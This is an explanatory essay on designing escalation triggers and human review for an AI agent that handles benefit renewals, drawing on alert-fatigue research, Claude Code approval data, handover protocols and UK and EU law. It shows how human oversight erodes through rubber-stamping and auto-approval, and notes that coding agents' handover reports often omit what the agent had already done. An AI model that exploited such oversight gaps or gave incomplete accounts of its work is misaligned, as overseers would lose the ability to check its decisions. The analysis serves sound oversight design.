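Real triggers overlap, which reduces the number of renewals they stop. A single blurred payslip can lower the agent's confidence, create an apparent conflict with the tax record and cause a failed upload. The ten triggers would stop 1,000 renewals if they always fired together and 10,000 if no two ever did.

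Because of this overlap, the number of times a trigger fires is a poor guide to how many reviews it adds. Suppose the trigger for conflicting records fires on 1,000 renewals, but other triggers would stop 900 of them anyway. Removing it would avoid only 100 reviews. The agency should count the cases that each trigger alone stops, and how many of those needed a person. Triggers that fire on the same cases also tend to miss the same ones, so ten overlapping triggers protect people less than ten that don't overlap.

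### What volume does to attention

The agency could accept nine-minute reviews, but people often check less carefully when they receive too many requests for review. The evidence for this comes from other kinds of work, since no published study seems to have measured the effect among officials reviewing a benefits agent's cases.

The closest setting is Riverside County, California, where the company Nava built an agent that fills in benefit applications for caseworkers. About a dozen staff used it in the second phase of the pilot, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026). Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* warns that asking for approval too often can lead to "rubber stamping", in which tired caseworkers accept whatever the agent suggests. Caseworkers also told the developers that they wouldn't want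 a tool that added redundant typing and checking.

The pilot, in which caseworkers used the agent with real families, had ended by August 2026 (Nava, 2026). The developers' advice includes no approval or error rates, so it is useful mainly as design experience. Riverside caseworkers can also ask the client about a doubtful answer during a live session, while a reviewer with a queue of strangers' files would have to write or phone.

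Better numbers exist for programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asks for permission before it runs commands on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

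Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The company used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to look closely than an official who signs a refusal. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline could reflect differences between testers who had seen many requests and those who had seen few. The 89% figure also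 doesn't measure how many safe commands the check would block, which an agency would need to know before using a similar check.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Some who reject a plan probably just prefer another approach, but the figure suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a long series of small ones. Asking less often needn't mean less oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupt it more often.

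The content of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A benefits reviewer who sees only "Approve renewal?" has the same problem. If the request instead showed "Pay £220 a month, based on a payslip that may read £1,130 or £1,180", she would know to check the payslip figure.

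Health researchers have studied this problem for longer and call it alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined about 1.3 million reminders that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. The reminders covered things like vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per appointment. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

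The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the following months. The Claude Code experiment measured a decline within a single session, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The health study gives a benefits agency reason to reduce repeated escalations and the number of questions in each case, as well as the total number of cases.

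Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so other differences between those who received more reminders and those who received fewer could explain part of the result. Accepting a reminder also isn't always right. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that staff may override an alert because it duplicates another or they know of an exception. But ignored alerts can also be serious. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off.

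### Ways to narrow a trigger

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they barely control. An agency that writes its own triggers has more options. The rules below are examples for the renewal agent.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace vague words | Escalate complex cases | Escalate if the claimant is self-employed, has several employers or has changed household since the last renewal |
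| Require a possible effect on the outcome | Escalate if the rent on the form differs from the record | Escalate if the two rents would lead to different awards |
| Combine weak signals | Escalate if the address is new, the payslip has an unfamiliar layout or the reply came late | Escalate if at least two of these are true |
| Ask one question first | Escalate if a payslip is missing | Ask for the payslip, and escalate if it doesn't arrive within 14 days or doesn't settle the amount |
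| Group questions at the start | Ask about each gap when the agent reaches it | Check the whole file first and ask about every gap together |
| Match the review to the doubt | Give every escalated case a full review | Send an unclear digit to a quick check and a disputed income to full review |
| Exempt minor, reversible actions | Escalate every change to a record | Let the agent save drafts and add notes to the file without approval |

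Escalation rules should use conditions that code can check. Code can't check whether a case is "complex" or "sensitive", and two officials may disagree about it. "Sensitive" could become "the file contains a medical document or the claimant mentions violence". But a condition that is easy to check can still be the wrong one. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts. It used diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general list of problems, rather than the diagnosis on admission. Such a rule could fire for someone with a broken leg who had depression years ago. Similarly, a benefits trigger should check whether the claimant is self-employed now, since an old business record may no longer matter.

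The agency can apply the materiality test for conflicting records to other triggers too, so that a doubt leads to a handover only if it could affect the outcome. If the agent isn't sure whether a payslip shows £1,130 or £1,180 but both figures lead to the same award, it can continue the renewal. It can also continue if a date of birth is unclear but nothing in the claim depends on age.

**Combined signals.** An agency can require two warning signals before the agent hands a case to a person. This saves a lot of time but can be dangerous because it misses more of the cases that need a person. Suppose three independent signals each appear in 5% of ordinary renewals. A rule that stops a case for any one signal would stop about 14% of them, or 2,850 of 20,000. A rule that requires two would stop fewer than 1%, or about 145. But if each signal appears in 60% of the cases that need a person, the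 first rule would catch 94% of those cases and the second only 65%. An agency should require two signals only when each signal is weak and a miss would do little harm. It can also send cases with one signal to a quick check.

The agent can ask the claimant a single question when a document is missing, as it can when records conflict, because she can often find a payslip faster than an official can. If she may run out of money before the 14 days end, the agent should escalate immediately and ask for the payslip at the same time. If she may be in danger, it should escalate whether or not she answers.

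An agent can interrupt people less often by grouping its questions. Nava's agent lists the information it expects to need at the start of a session. After that, it pauses only for missing details it shouldn't guess, such as income, and asks for one review of the finished form. The renewal agent could ask for a missing payslip and a rent letter in the same message, and could send reviewers all its questions about a case together. Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's file for another purpose.

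The software should also store reviewers' answers, so that once a reviewer has confirmed that a payslip shows £1,130, it doesn't escalate the same question again unless new evidence arrives. Some medical alarms use a refractory period, a set time after an alert when the alarm can't sound again. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* tested periods of 12 and 24 hours in a model for children's intensive care. A timed pause would be risky in a benefits service, because a claimant might send a worrying message an hour after a harmless one. It's safer to suppress only the question that the reviewer has settled.

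**Quick checks.** If a quick check takes three minutes, 1,200 hours are enough for about 2,800 full reviews and 5,200 quick checks. Reviewers could therefore handle all 8,000 cases with the triggers unchanged, as long as no more than about a third need full review. However, reviewers can easily start approving quick checks without reading them. For an unclear payslip, the reviewer could type in the figure before seeing the agent's reading, and code could compare the two. This would also reduce the risk that the reviewer defers to the agent. A reviewer who finds something more serious must be able to send the case to full review.

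Evidence for sorting alerts by seriousness is still limited. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, tiered alert systems have proved feasible in single-site studies.

Canada's guide exempts minor, reversible actions from its review step. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a sequence that an agency could use to apply such an exemption. Code first blocks forbidden actions, then allows a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person.

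An action that is easy to undo in the record, such as sending a letter, may still do lasting harm if the letter goes to the wrong house. The agency can avoid much of this risk by letting the agent work on a separate copy of the case, where it can freely calculate and draft. Triggers then apply when it tries to pay money, send a letter or change the real record. Coding agents use a similar boundary, called a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. A separate copy only works if the boundary is configured correctly, so that the agent can't, for example, send real letters from it.

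Before adopting a narrower rule, an agency should test it on past renewals that officials have already checked. Suppose the old rule escalates 1,000 of those renewals, of which 20 needed a person, while the new rule escalates 300, including 19 of the 20. The new rule avoids 700 reviews, saving £10,500 at £15 each, but misses one more case that needed a person. The change is worthwhile if that mistake would cost £300 to put right, but not if someone would lose their home.

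Some evidence for narrowing the conditions for escalation covers only the benefits. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre that judged 92% of its alerts clinically insignificant. After the centre made its alert conditions more selective, the number of alerts fell by 75% and staff accepted more of those that remained. Higher acceptance doesn't show whether any of the lost alerts were important.

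### Triggers that a staff shortage must not narrow

An agency shouldn't narrow these triggers to shorten a queue:

- decisions that the law reserves for a person, including discretionary ones
- refusals, reductions, suspensions, penalties and findings of dishonesty
- signs that somebody may be in danger
- hardship that would arrive before anyone could correct a mistake
- requests for a person.

The agency can still correct one of these triggers when it fires on the wrong cases. If a distress detector keeps flagging "this form is killing me", developers can adjust it to distinguish such complaints from real distress. A long queue doesn't justify raising the detector's threshold, because the people in danger are no safer than before. To separate corrections from attempts to shorten the queue, the agency could require evidence from checked cases for every change to these triggers, and approval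 from someone who isn't responsible for the size of the queue.

The listed triggers take up much of the available time. In the invented agency, 600 adverse decisions take 200 hours of staff time a month, and 1,000 requests for a person take 167. Spending three minutes on each of 1,000 distress alerts would add 50. That leaves about 780 of the 1,200 hours, enough for roughly 2,350 full reviews of other cases. Any savings must therefore come mostly from cases escalated because of doubts about confidence, unfamiliar circumstances or minor conflicts.

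### What if there still aren't enough reviewers?

An agency can rank the escalated cases by risk and have staff review as many as they can manage, starting with the riskiest. If 8,000 cases arrive and 1,000 of them are serious, reviewers who take 3,600 in order of arrival will reach about 450 of the serious ones. With a good ranking, they might reach 900. While the number of staff is fixed, it's hard to defend a method that reaches fewer serious cases.

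The opposing view is that the agency shouldn't treat the number of staff as fixed when it decides how much work to give the agent. On this view, if it doesn't have enough staff to review every case that needs a person, it should let the agent do less. Ranking leaves 100 serious cases unread. Either the agent completes them without the review that the triggers were meant to ensure, or they wait and the claimants may lose money.

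Carer's Allowance shows what can happen when staff leave alerts unchecked. This British benefit is for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. Anyone who earns a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole payment for that week. Data from the tax authority trigger an alert when a carer may have earned too much. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that the Department for Work and Pensions examined only about half of these alerts between 2019 and 2024. The number of people with an outstanding overpayment debt rose from 80,169 in 2018/19 to 136,730 in 2023/24, and the total debt rose from £150 million to £250 million.

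Besides the unread alerts, Sayce blames rules and guidance so unclear that carers couldn't tell which earnings they had to report. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019/20 to £988 in 2023/24, so DWP may have been finding problems earlier. The alerts came from ordinary data matching, not an AI agent, but an agent's escalations would be just as useless if nobody read them.

Ranking cases by the amount owed today puts a new alert at the bottom of the list, just when the problem is easiest to fix. At the 2025/26 Carer's Allowance rate, a carer who earns slightly over the limit owes £83.30 after one week and about £4,330 after a year. The agency should rank cases by the harm that will have built up by the time somebody reads them.

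DWP later decided to add 20 people to a team of just over 70 so that it could check every alert, according to BBC News' *Extra staff to check Carer's Allowance overpayments*. The team had been leaving half of the alerts unread. If 20 more people are enough, an increase in staff of less than 30% will double the share it checks, so the shortage may have been fairly cheap to fix.

Doing less can also add to staff's workload. If the agent stops handling renewals, staff have to process them from the beginning, which probably takes longer than reviewing the agent's work. The agency can more easily pause work that it chooses to start, such as searches for past overpayments, as HMRC did with its child benefit enquiries. If the law allows, the agency could also renew awards every 15 months instead of every 12, which would eventually reduce monthly renewals from 20,000 to 16,000.

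The two positions are therefore partly compatible. An agency can use ranking to order the queue and choose among optional reviews, while the reviews that a person must carry out limit how much optional work the agent starts. Suppose reviewers have 300 spare hours in a month, enough for 900 full reviews, and 60% of the matches in a planned overpayment search would need a full review. The agent should then start work on no more than 1,500 matches that month.

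### Claimants use AI too

The agency has much less control over how many people apply, and AI tools may be increasing that number. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 recent surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to the public's use of AI. Government officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 cases. Nine involved benefits and social protection. In one Brazilian case, people tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

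In 87% of the cases, people used language models to help write text, which they usually submitted themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these surges or that their cases show how common such surges are. They included only services where somebody had publicly blamed AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. More applications aren't necessarily a problem for the public, since many people may be claiming money they were always entitled to but couldn't work out how to get.

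The number of renewals can't grow faster than the number of existing awards, so the invented agency may notice longer submissions first. The researchers classified 90% of their cases as increases in complexity, 60% as increases in number, and half as both. If longer letters raise the average review from 20 minutes to 30, the same 1,200 hours cover 2,400 cases instead of 3,600. AI-written letters could also set off more triggers, for example if every letter included a standard paragraph about hardship.

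Governments have responded to 14 of the surges by making access harder and to 21 by introducing AI tools of their own. Obstacles such as fees or compulsory appointments are quick to introduce, but they particularly deter poorer people and those with less digital experience. Many jurisdictions also prohibit fees for welfare applications. A benefits agency might be tempted to hide the option to speak to a person, which would similarly deter people who need help.

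Schmitz and colleagues suggest structured forms as one way to handle more demand. A renewal form can include the question "Has your rent changed?" and a box for the new amount, so that code can check the answer and nobody has to search for it in a ten-page letter. The form still needs space for facts that its questions don't cover. The agency should also time a sample of reviews each month, because longer submissions can take reviewers more time even when the number of escalations hasn't changed.

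## What has to happen after a trigger fires?

Suppose the invented agency's agent is about to cut a woman's award from £220 a month to £170, and a trigger stops it. The case goes to an official who sees the proposed amount and a button marked "approve". He can't open her payslip, has three minutes for the case and doesn't know how the agency treats bonuses. He will probably approve the cut, so she will get the same award as she would have without the trigger.

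The trigger protects her only if the official can reach a different result. He needs the authority to change the award, information other than the agent's conclusion, time to read it and enough skill to spot a mistake. The Australian officials who never exercised their discretion showed that having a person take part isn't enough.

### What is meaningful human involvement?

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a draft of its revised guidance on when this is the case (*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026)). According to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026), the ICO expects a reviewer to have the authority, information and genuine capacity to change the outcome before the decision takes effect.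 Clicking "approve" without independent analysis doesn't qualify. The legal publisher Chambers describes the standard as "active and genuine" involvement.

The words "before the decision takes effect" matter a lot for benefits. If an agency stops a payment on Monday and an official first reads the file on Friday, the claimant has already lost money because of a decision nobody had reviewed.

The ICO released the draft alongside a study of recruitment that drew on evidence from more than 30 employers. Many believed their software only supported human decisions, but their managers lacked the time, information or authority to overrule it. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably breaking the rules. Its draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), also found that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The evidence concerns hiring, but the same articles of the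 law apply to a benefits agency.

Tech Times also reports that the ICO considers it unfair to review some candidates and not others at the same stage of hiring. Escalation triggers are designed to send only some claimants' cases to a person, so an agency should be able to give a reason for each difference in treatment. Conflicting records of a claimant's income would be a good reason, unlike a short queue that day.

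None of this was final when the consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to finish the guidance over the summer and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that the ICO expects approval thresholds to be in proportion to what an agent can do with personal data. The ICO mentions human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging practice but doesn't list those actions.

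EU regulators have used a similar test since 2018, when the European Data Protection Board endorsed guidelines on automated decisions. The guidelines rule out token reviews. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a commentary on a fine for automated account deactivations, warns that a nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to satisfy the EU rules. But no person had assessed those accounts, so the case doesn't settle how thorough a review must be.

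### From the agent to a named official

When a trigger fires, code should block the disputed action in every program that could carry it out, including an old overnight job that ends unrenewed awards. The agent can keep collecting documents, as long as nothing it does settles the question. Code should also set the interim position, which is what happens to the payment while the case waits, in the same step, because the award could run out during a delay of even an hour.

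The case then needs an owner. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for recording how people and agents pass work to each other. The draft comes from a company, Brightbeam AI. An agent that declines to decide records a typed reason, meaning a category that other software can act on. CHAP gives three examples, which the invented agency could use to choose the right official:

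| Typed reason | Example | Who gets the case |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | A claimant can't find the payslip that would explain her income | A caseworker who can phone the employer |
| Policy conflict | A trip abroad fits two rules with different results | A specialist who may decide which rule applies |
| Authority boundary | The agent is about to refuse a claim | An official with the power to refuse or grant it |

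CHAP keeps these reasons separate from a timeout, because a case the agent declined to decide needs somebody's judgement, while one that timed out may only need another attempt. When one participant hands work to another, the software reassigns it after the recipient accepts, so that two teams don't each think the other has the case. Tasks can also carry deadlines. In one invented example, an insurance claimant mentions that she was driving to her mother's funeral, and a senior handler must look at her claim within four hours.

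A CHAP agent can ask a person a quick question with a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. A default may be fine for choosing between a refund and a replacement, but in a benefits service it should never cost the claimant money.

CHAP's log is also permanent. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with people's right to have their data deleted, and recommend storing sensitive content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the log. An agency should do this at least for messages about suicide or abuse. Shahid and colleagues also acknowledge that the protocol can't stop a person from approving something without reading it. CHAP has working software and technical tests, but no published trial has tested whether it improves decisions.

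### What the official needs to see

Agents often leave out part of what the next person needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined the reports that coding agents wrote when they couldn't get past a problem. A useful report had to state what was blocking the agent, what it had already done, what help it needed, and how to tell when work could resume. Of the reports, 74.1% were sufficient and 25.9% only partly so. The agents reliably described what had broken but often omitted what they had already fixed or checked.

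A benefits official would feel the same omission as wasted time, because he would check the rent again without knowing that the agent had confirmed it. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes a longer list, with the full conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when it failed, and a summary that names the trigger. For the woman whose award the agent was about to cut, a handover based on both lists might look like this:

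| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Her request | Renew the award at £220 a month |
| Question for the official | Should the award use £900 or £1,150 as her monthly income? |
| Evidence | Her form, the employer's payroll record and her messages, all as originals |
| Conflict | £900 gives an award of £220, and £1,150 gives £170 |
| Steps already tried | The agent asked about the difference on 3 July. She said £250 was a bonus but couldn't find the payslip |
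| Already settled | Rent, address and savings |
| Trigger | Two records lead to different awards |
| Interim position | She keeps receiving £220 |
| Deadline | 24 July |

Staff who take over a case need the original documents as well as the agent's summary, because if the agent has misread a payslip, its summary will repeat the mistake in clear, confident prose. *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on human oversight of AI in US public benefits (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), recommends giving staff the raw data that a claimant entered as well as the system's interpretation. Ordinary code should attach the original documents so that the agent can't leave any out.

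*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes commercial products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that give staff the conversation history or a summary. It found no evidence that the products check whether the person has understood it. An agency can roughly check this by having the official enter the income figure and the reason for choosing it. A blank reason suggests the official may not have read the transcript.

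The claimant needs a message too. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe benefit notices so vague or contradictory that people make several trips to an office, or spend hours on the phone, to find out what they have to prove. A better notice for this case could be short:

"An official needs to decide which income figure to use for your renewal. We will keep paying you £220 a month until they decide. If the final amount is lower, you may have to repay up to £50 for each month. You should hear from us by 24 July. A copy of your June payslip would help. You can reply 'call me' if you need to speak to someone."

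The software should send such a message automatically, unless someone else may read it and the reason for the escalation could put the claimant in danger.

### Should the official see the agent's answer first?

The table above deliberately leaves out the agent's recommendation. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Some saw its answer before making their own judgement and others saw it afterwards. Wrong answers made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the answer first. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite this result and advise agencies to experiment with the order in which staff see information.

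An agency could therefore ask the official for a provisional answer, then show him the agent's and let him change his mind. If the two answers still differ, he would record why. He can still benefit from the agent's answer if it includes something he missed. He may cling to his first answer out of pride, but even if that answer is wrong, he reached it without being influenced by the agent's mistake.

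The extra work is modest for serious cases. If this adds three minutes to each of the invented agency's 600 adverse decisions, it adds 30 hours a month to the 200 they already need. The official will still know that a trigger fired, and he may guess what the agent thought. The agency can't hide the trigger without hiding the conflict he has to resolve, but it can at least word the question neutrally, for example "Which income should the award use?" rather than "Did the claimant under-report her income?"

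The experiments used simulated trials, so the effect may be larger or smaller for benefits officials who know the rules and can phone the claimant. An agency can test both orders on old cases before choosing one.

### What happens to the payment in the meantime?

Payments during a review often matter more to the claimant than the final decision. Suppose the woman's review takes three months. The agency can keep paying £220, suspend the award, or provisionally pay the £170 she is entitled to whichever figure is correct.

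| Interim position | If her figure is right | If the employer's figure is right |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at £220 | She gets the correct amount | She is overpaid by £150 |
| Suspend | She waits for £660 | She waits for £510 |
| Pay £170 provisionally | She waits for £150 | She gets the correct amount |

Suspension is hard to justify here, because she qualifies whichever record is right. Provisional payment avoids an overpayment, but it also imposes part of the cut the agency wanted before anyone has decided that the cut is correct. If losing £50 a month would leave her short of food, the agency should keep paying the full amount.

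The choice is harder when the dispute is about whether somebody qualifies at all, because no part of the award is undisputed. If such claimants resembled those in HMRC's first child benefit rollout, about 60 in every 100 would be eligible. Suspending awards of £200 a month for all 100 during a three-month wait would withhold £36,000 from eligible people. Continuing to pay them all would give £24,000 to ineligible people. The agency can pay back the £36,000 later and recover some of the £24,000, so the two may look similar in its accounts. But the agency can usually manage while it waits for its money, whereas a claimant may be evicted before the arrears arrive, and the arrears can't reverse that.

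The US Supreme Court relied on a similar argument in *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), which requires a hearing before a state ends welfare payments. If the state stops them by mistake, the recipient may have nothing to live on while contesting the decision.

Continued payments can also leave claimants in debt. US households that receive SNAP can usually keep their old benefits if they appeal promptly, but they have to repay the difference if they lose. A family that fears this debt may turn down money it is entitled to. Where the law allows, an agency could bear any overpayment that builds up after its deadline for the review. If the deadline were one month and the review took three, the woman would owe at most £50 instead of £150. The agency would also have a financial reason to finish on time.

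The old payment should stop in some cases. If a thief has changed the bank details on a claim, continuing to pay helps only the thief, so the agency should hold that payment, contact the claimant and pay her another way the same day. New claimants have no old payment to continue, so they need an advance or an emergency payment instead, and the agency needs a legal power to make it.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming a positive decision when they can't review a case in time, but don't estimate the cost or discuss which benefits this would suit. Presuming approval seems reasonable for renewing a small monthly award, since the agency can change the amount later. It would work badly for a council flat, because another family would miss out on the flat and the agency couldn't easily take it back.

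### When waiting becomes a refusal

If a claimant's award runs out while her case is in a queue, her payments stop and she has no refusal to appeal against. French administrative law deals with part of this problem. If an authority doesn't answer a request for money within two months, the applicant can generally treat the silence as a refusal and challenge it.

An agency should decide in advance what happens when an official misses the deadline. Code can pass the case to a second named official, extend the interim payment and give the claimant a new date. If the second official also misses the deadline, the case should go to the manager responsible for the queue. A missed deadline should never automatically close the case or lower its priority, even though either would make the waiting-time figures look better.

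Officials also need a way to pass on cases they can't decide. If the official who receives the woman's case has no power to ignore a bonus, he should be able to send the case on with his reasons, and the original deadline should still apply. If the deadline restarted with each transfer, three teams could each meet a ten-day target while she waited a month.

### Do people correct automated advice?

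Even a perfect handover depends on officials noticing mistakes, and the researcher Ben Green doubts that they reliably do. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software. If the software then harms someone, the agency can blame the official who approved its output. Green wants agencies first to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and then to give the public a say in whether to go ahead.

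Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept much of the evidence behind this. They report that people struggle to judge the accuracy of algorithmic advice even after training, and that people who consider it don't necessarily make better decisions than those working alone. They also write that hearing officers in benefit appeals often defer to the system. Yet they say in their introduction that human oversight improves outcomes, citing an article by Green that mostly argues the opposite. They acknowledge that existing research doesn't show which techniques work in benefits.

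Experiments in public administration give mixed evidence of automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three studies in the Netherlands that compared how far people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. The studies had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and everyone in the third was a civil servant. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three studies.

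That result doesn't rule out that people defer too much to both. In the second study, participants were also more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whichever source it came from. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which was then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

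The best evidence that officials can catch mistakes comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff were experienced and were making real decisions. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

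The HMRC staff who suspended child benefit worked only from incomplete travel data, and a second look at the same data would have changed little. Review is most likely to help when the official can get information the agent didn't have, for example by phoning the claimant.

Green's criticism is also weaker against a well-designed trigger than against a rule that somebody must approve every output, because an official who has to choose between £900 and £1,150 has a specific question and a reason to doubt the agent. But this holds only when cases reach officials early enough and in manageable numbers. Otherwise, officials may put less effort into each one, as the Alibaba experiment and the research on alert fatigue suggest.

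Incentives can undo the other safeguards. If agreeing with the agent takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation, busy officials will agree more often than they should. The agency can ask officials for a short reason whether they agree or disagree. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn against rewarding speed and say agencies should state whether staff may overrule the system completely or only adjust its result by a certain margin.

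An agency can test whether its reviewers improve decisions before it relies on them. Suppose it gives them 1,000 old cases with known answers, of which the AI agent got 900 right and 100 wrong. If the reviewers correct 60 of the 100 mistakes but wrongly overturn 5% of the 900 right answers, they fix 60 cases and spoil 45, a net gain of 15. If they overturn 8% of the right answers, they spoil 72, which leaves 12 more mistakes than the agent made alone. The agency should also count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, because the net figure doesn't show who gains and who loses.

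A poor result doesn't mean the agent should decide alone, particularly where the law requires a person. The agency could give reviewers more time or better evidence and repeat the test. If reviewers keep correcting the same mistake, somebody with more authority should repair the system. For example, if software regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say front-line staff shouldn't have to correct the error one case at a time. They also say an agency must be able to return quickly to a process run entirely by people, so it has to keep enough staff who know how to decide a case from the beginning.

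## How can an agency find cases that should have been escalated?

An agency has to search for missed escalations among the cases that the agent completed because, unlike needless escalations, they don't reach a reviewer. For each case it checks, the agency needs to know whether the outcome was right and whether a person should have decided the case. If the agent correctly refuses a claim even though the law reserves refusals for an official, the outcome is right, but the case should still have been escalated.

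### What appeals leave out

Complaints and appeals are easy to count, but they reveal only some of the wrong decisions. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a statistical bulletin on a British disability benefit, covers 3.6 million first decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. DWP refused 46% of these claims, or about 1.66 million. By March 2026, claimants had asked it to reconsider 710,000 of the decisions, which they must do before they can appeal. Some of them already had an award and wanted a higher one. Even if every request had come from a refused claimant, 57% of those refused would not have asked.

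Claimants appealed against 7% of all these decisions, and tribunals overturned 65% of those that reached a hearing. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 65% can't be applied to those who didn't, but some of them would probably have won. For reviews of existing awards, which are closer to the invented agency's renewals, claimants appealed against only 4% of decisions, and tribunals overturned 80% of those that reached a hearing. DWP staff made these decisions, so the figures don't measure an agent's mistakes, but people would have much the same reasons for not challenging an agent's decisions.

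*PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (DWP, 2026) reports on interviews with 37 claimants, 20 of whom hadn't challenged their decision. Some were satisfied. Others were exhausted or thought a challenge was pointless, and one said, "I don't remember seeing anything written on the letter saying you could challenge." Language barriers and problems with interpreters also influenced people's choices. The sample is too small to show how common each reason is, but an agency that relies on appeals to find mistakes will tend to miss those affecting people who are exhausted or struggle with English. Its triggers may also be most likely to miss these people's cases.

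Appeals are slow as well. In April 2026, the median reconsideration of a new claim took 43 days. If officials review 3,600 of the invented agency's 20,000 monthly renewals, the agent completes the other 16,400. At that rate, it would complete more than another 23,000 in 43 days. Claimants also don't appeal against overpayments they haven't noticed.

### Random checks of completed cases

American unemployment agencies already look for mistakes that nobody has reported. According to the US Department of Labor, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent investigators audit them. *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the workers' rights group NELP, adds that states must take part and that the audits aim to find system-wide problems. Sampling denials separately ensures that investigators see enough of them.

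An agency auditing its agent should count missed escalations separately from procedural errors such as late letters, because a combined error rate can be misleading. For example, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, found errors in 44.5% of the cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended a household's benefits in fiscal year 2023, up from 23% in 2016. Those errors include procedural mistakes, unclear notices and late action as well as wrong decisions, so the share of households that wrongly lost benefits may be much lower.

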